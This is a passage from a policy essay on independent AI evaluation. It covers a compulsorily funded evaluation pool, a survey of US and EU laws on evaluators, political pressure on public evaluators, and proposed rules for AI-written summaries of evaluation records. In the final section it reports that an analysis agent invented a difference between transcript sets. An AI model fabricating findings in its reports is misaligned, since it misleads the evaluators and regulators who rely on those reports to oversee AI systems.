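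Public evaluation is strongest against capture through fees or the threat of losing access. Cultural capture can still happen, as Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests, and a government may also pressure the evaluator.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them negotiate with the evaluator. Their design works roughly as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee into a fund, on a sliding scale.
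2. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for which kinds of work.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for a job with a plan that names the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee working for the fund's administrator compares prices only among bids that meet the technical requirements.
4. The developer can object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a friendlier one.
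5. If the developer refuses a request for evidence, it has to propose an alternative. An arbitration authority then makes a final, binding decision.
6. If the developer disputes a finding, a panel of one or more other IVOs reviews it.
7. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

The review panel is modeled on a power of Britain's financial regulator, which can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. A protected reserve in the fund would pay for the panel, repeat tests and responses to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

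Under this design, the developer could not withhold a contract after an adverse report. The evaluator's future work would instead depend partly on how well its past evaluations did in the designation body's quality reviews.

An IVO could also report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. Suppose it sets out to check ten safety claims, and the developer supplies evidence for seven, all of which hold up. The IVO would report seven supported claims and three that it couldn't assess, and explain why. If it reported only that it found no problems, the developer would benefit from withholding the rest of the evidence. Reporting the gaps shows readers that evidence is missing, which Grossman and Milgrom's argument about disclosure requires. But the developer loses little unless a regulator, insurer or customer treats "insufficient evidence" as bad news.

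The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown the fund itself would improve evaluations, since the Gujarat experiment tested central payment only alongside other changes. Most of the institutions in the design either don't exist or have no mandate over IVOs. And if a single fund buys most evaluations, an IVO that displeases its administrator may find no other client.

Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by proposing to introduce the rules in stages, starting with what a designation body can already check, such as expertise and quality management. The administrator would operate under the designation body but be governed separately. They also cite working precedents. Listed companies in the United States pay compulsory fees that fund the PCAOB. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, and its Research and Review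 Committees evaluate projects independently of the funders and of each other.

The payments would need to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding. A voluntary fund for AI evaluation would leave evaluators similarly dependent on developers.

A pooled fund mainly addresses capture through fees. The repeat tests could also catch honest errors if they use different methods. The fund does less to address the shared outlook that Kalkar and colleagues also worry about. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too may have a stake in a larger role for evaluators.

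The public would also see less of each evaluation than some invited evaluators now publish. The developer and the designation body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. Insurers and companies that use the system would get the findings relevant to that use, and bodies that settle disputes would get the parts relevant to the case. The public would get a structured statement of the scope, the result and its limitations, and anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This would protect trade secrets but make it hard for outsiders to find an evaluator's mistakes.

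### What the laws require so far

Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American measures as they stood in October 2026. The table adds the European rules:

| Law or bill | Status | What it requires of developers | Who approves or chooses evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No duty to obtain an evaluation | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | None listed; AI auditors must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
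| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No approving body named |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | An assessment every six months for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce licenses IVOs |
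| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | Access for the AI Office when it evaluates a model | The Commission, which may appoint independent experts |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | External evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer |

Of the enacted American laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. California has set up a way to recognise good evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them, so its effect will depend on whether customers, insurers or courts start to ask for a designated IVO. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override some state laws on AI if Congress passes it.

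The survey mentions no pooled fund in any of these American measures. Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but it is unclear whether this allows developers to pay their own auditors an ordinary fee, as listed companies do. If it doesn't, someone else has to pay. In the EU, public money pays for evaluations by the AI Office, while the code of practice leaves developers to arrange external evaluations themselves.

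A state that designates or approves IVOs can presumably withdraw its approval, but a developer in a voluntary scheme can drop an evaluator it dislikes sooner by not rehiring it. The survey describes no routine inspection of finished evaluations, and no body comparable to the PCAOB inspects them in Europe. EU judges can review a fine, but they would be reviewing the Commission's decision, and only if it had imposed one.

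As the survey describes them, none of the American measures guarantees access to the raw record, though the full statutes may include details that a short survey leaves out. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can request access to the model and any additional information it needs to judge compliance. It is less clear how far this power extends to models that a developer uses only internally.

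The definition of a serious finding may matter as much as who makes the finding. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, an independent evaluator could document many lesser faults without the government acting on any of them. The proposal may illustrate Stigler's point that an industry can gain by shaping its own regulation, though a high threshold can also reflect a sincere wish to avoid needless interference.

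### A public evaluator under political pressure

A government could influence a public evaluator through the evaluator's budget, its leadership or limits on what it may investigate. The government may dislike a warning about a domestic company if it wants to attract AI investment, or may want evidence against a developer with which it is in a dispute.

Control over licences gives a government similar influence over private evaluators. The Straits Times reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. If the Department of Commerce shared these doubts, it could refuse METR a licence under the FRONTIER AI Act, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether the concern was real or a pretext. Published criteria and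 a right of appeal would help. Kalkar and colleagues note that the body that designates evaluators could be private, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, publishes its criteria and allows appeals.

Courts, legislators and public auditors can check a public evaluator, but they need records to do so. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about an algorithm it used. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. A public AI evaluator that stored its evidence using a developer's own tools could face the same problem.

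Another country's evaluator might be a better check, because two governments are less likely to want the same false answer. If UK AISI and its American counterpart tested the same version of a model and published separately, a large disagreement would at least show that their results needed explaining. Both could still miss the same technical problems, and the developer would have to give both of them access.

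### Rules for machine-written summaries

Neither Article 92 nor any of the American measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, mentions machine-written summaries. Transluce's published terms don't cover them either, though its staff will have many transcripts to review in six weeks and will probably need AI to do it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose general rules that would help if lawmakers adopted them. Reports would have to link each conclusion to its evidence, record the analytical decisions behind it, and distinguish tests planned in advance from later exploration. In the Hugging Face investigation, an analysis agent invented a difference between two sets of transcripts. Under these rules, such a claim would have no evidence to link to. But readers couldn't tell from the links what an agent left out, and the rules don't specify how much of the record a person must read.

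Brundage and colleagues would allow AI summaries of sensitive material, but a law that accepted them without conditions could let a developer replace the raw record with a summary and still claim to have given access. A safer law would require the developer to let at least one cleared person outside the company compare a random part of the summary with the original.

A rule could also require an evaluator's report to identify the findings that rest on an AI system's reading of the record, name the system, and give the share of known cases the system found. Without such a rule, an auditor in Illinois who had an AI system read all of a developer's records and then signed the resulting report might still count as competent.
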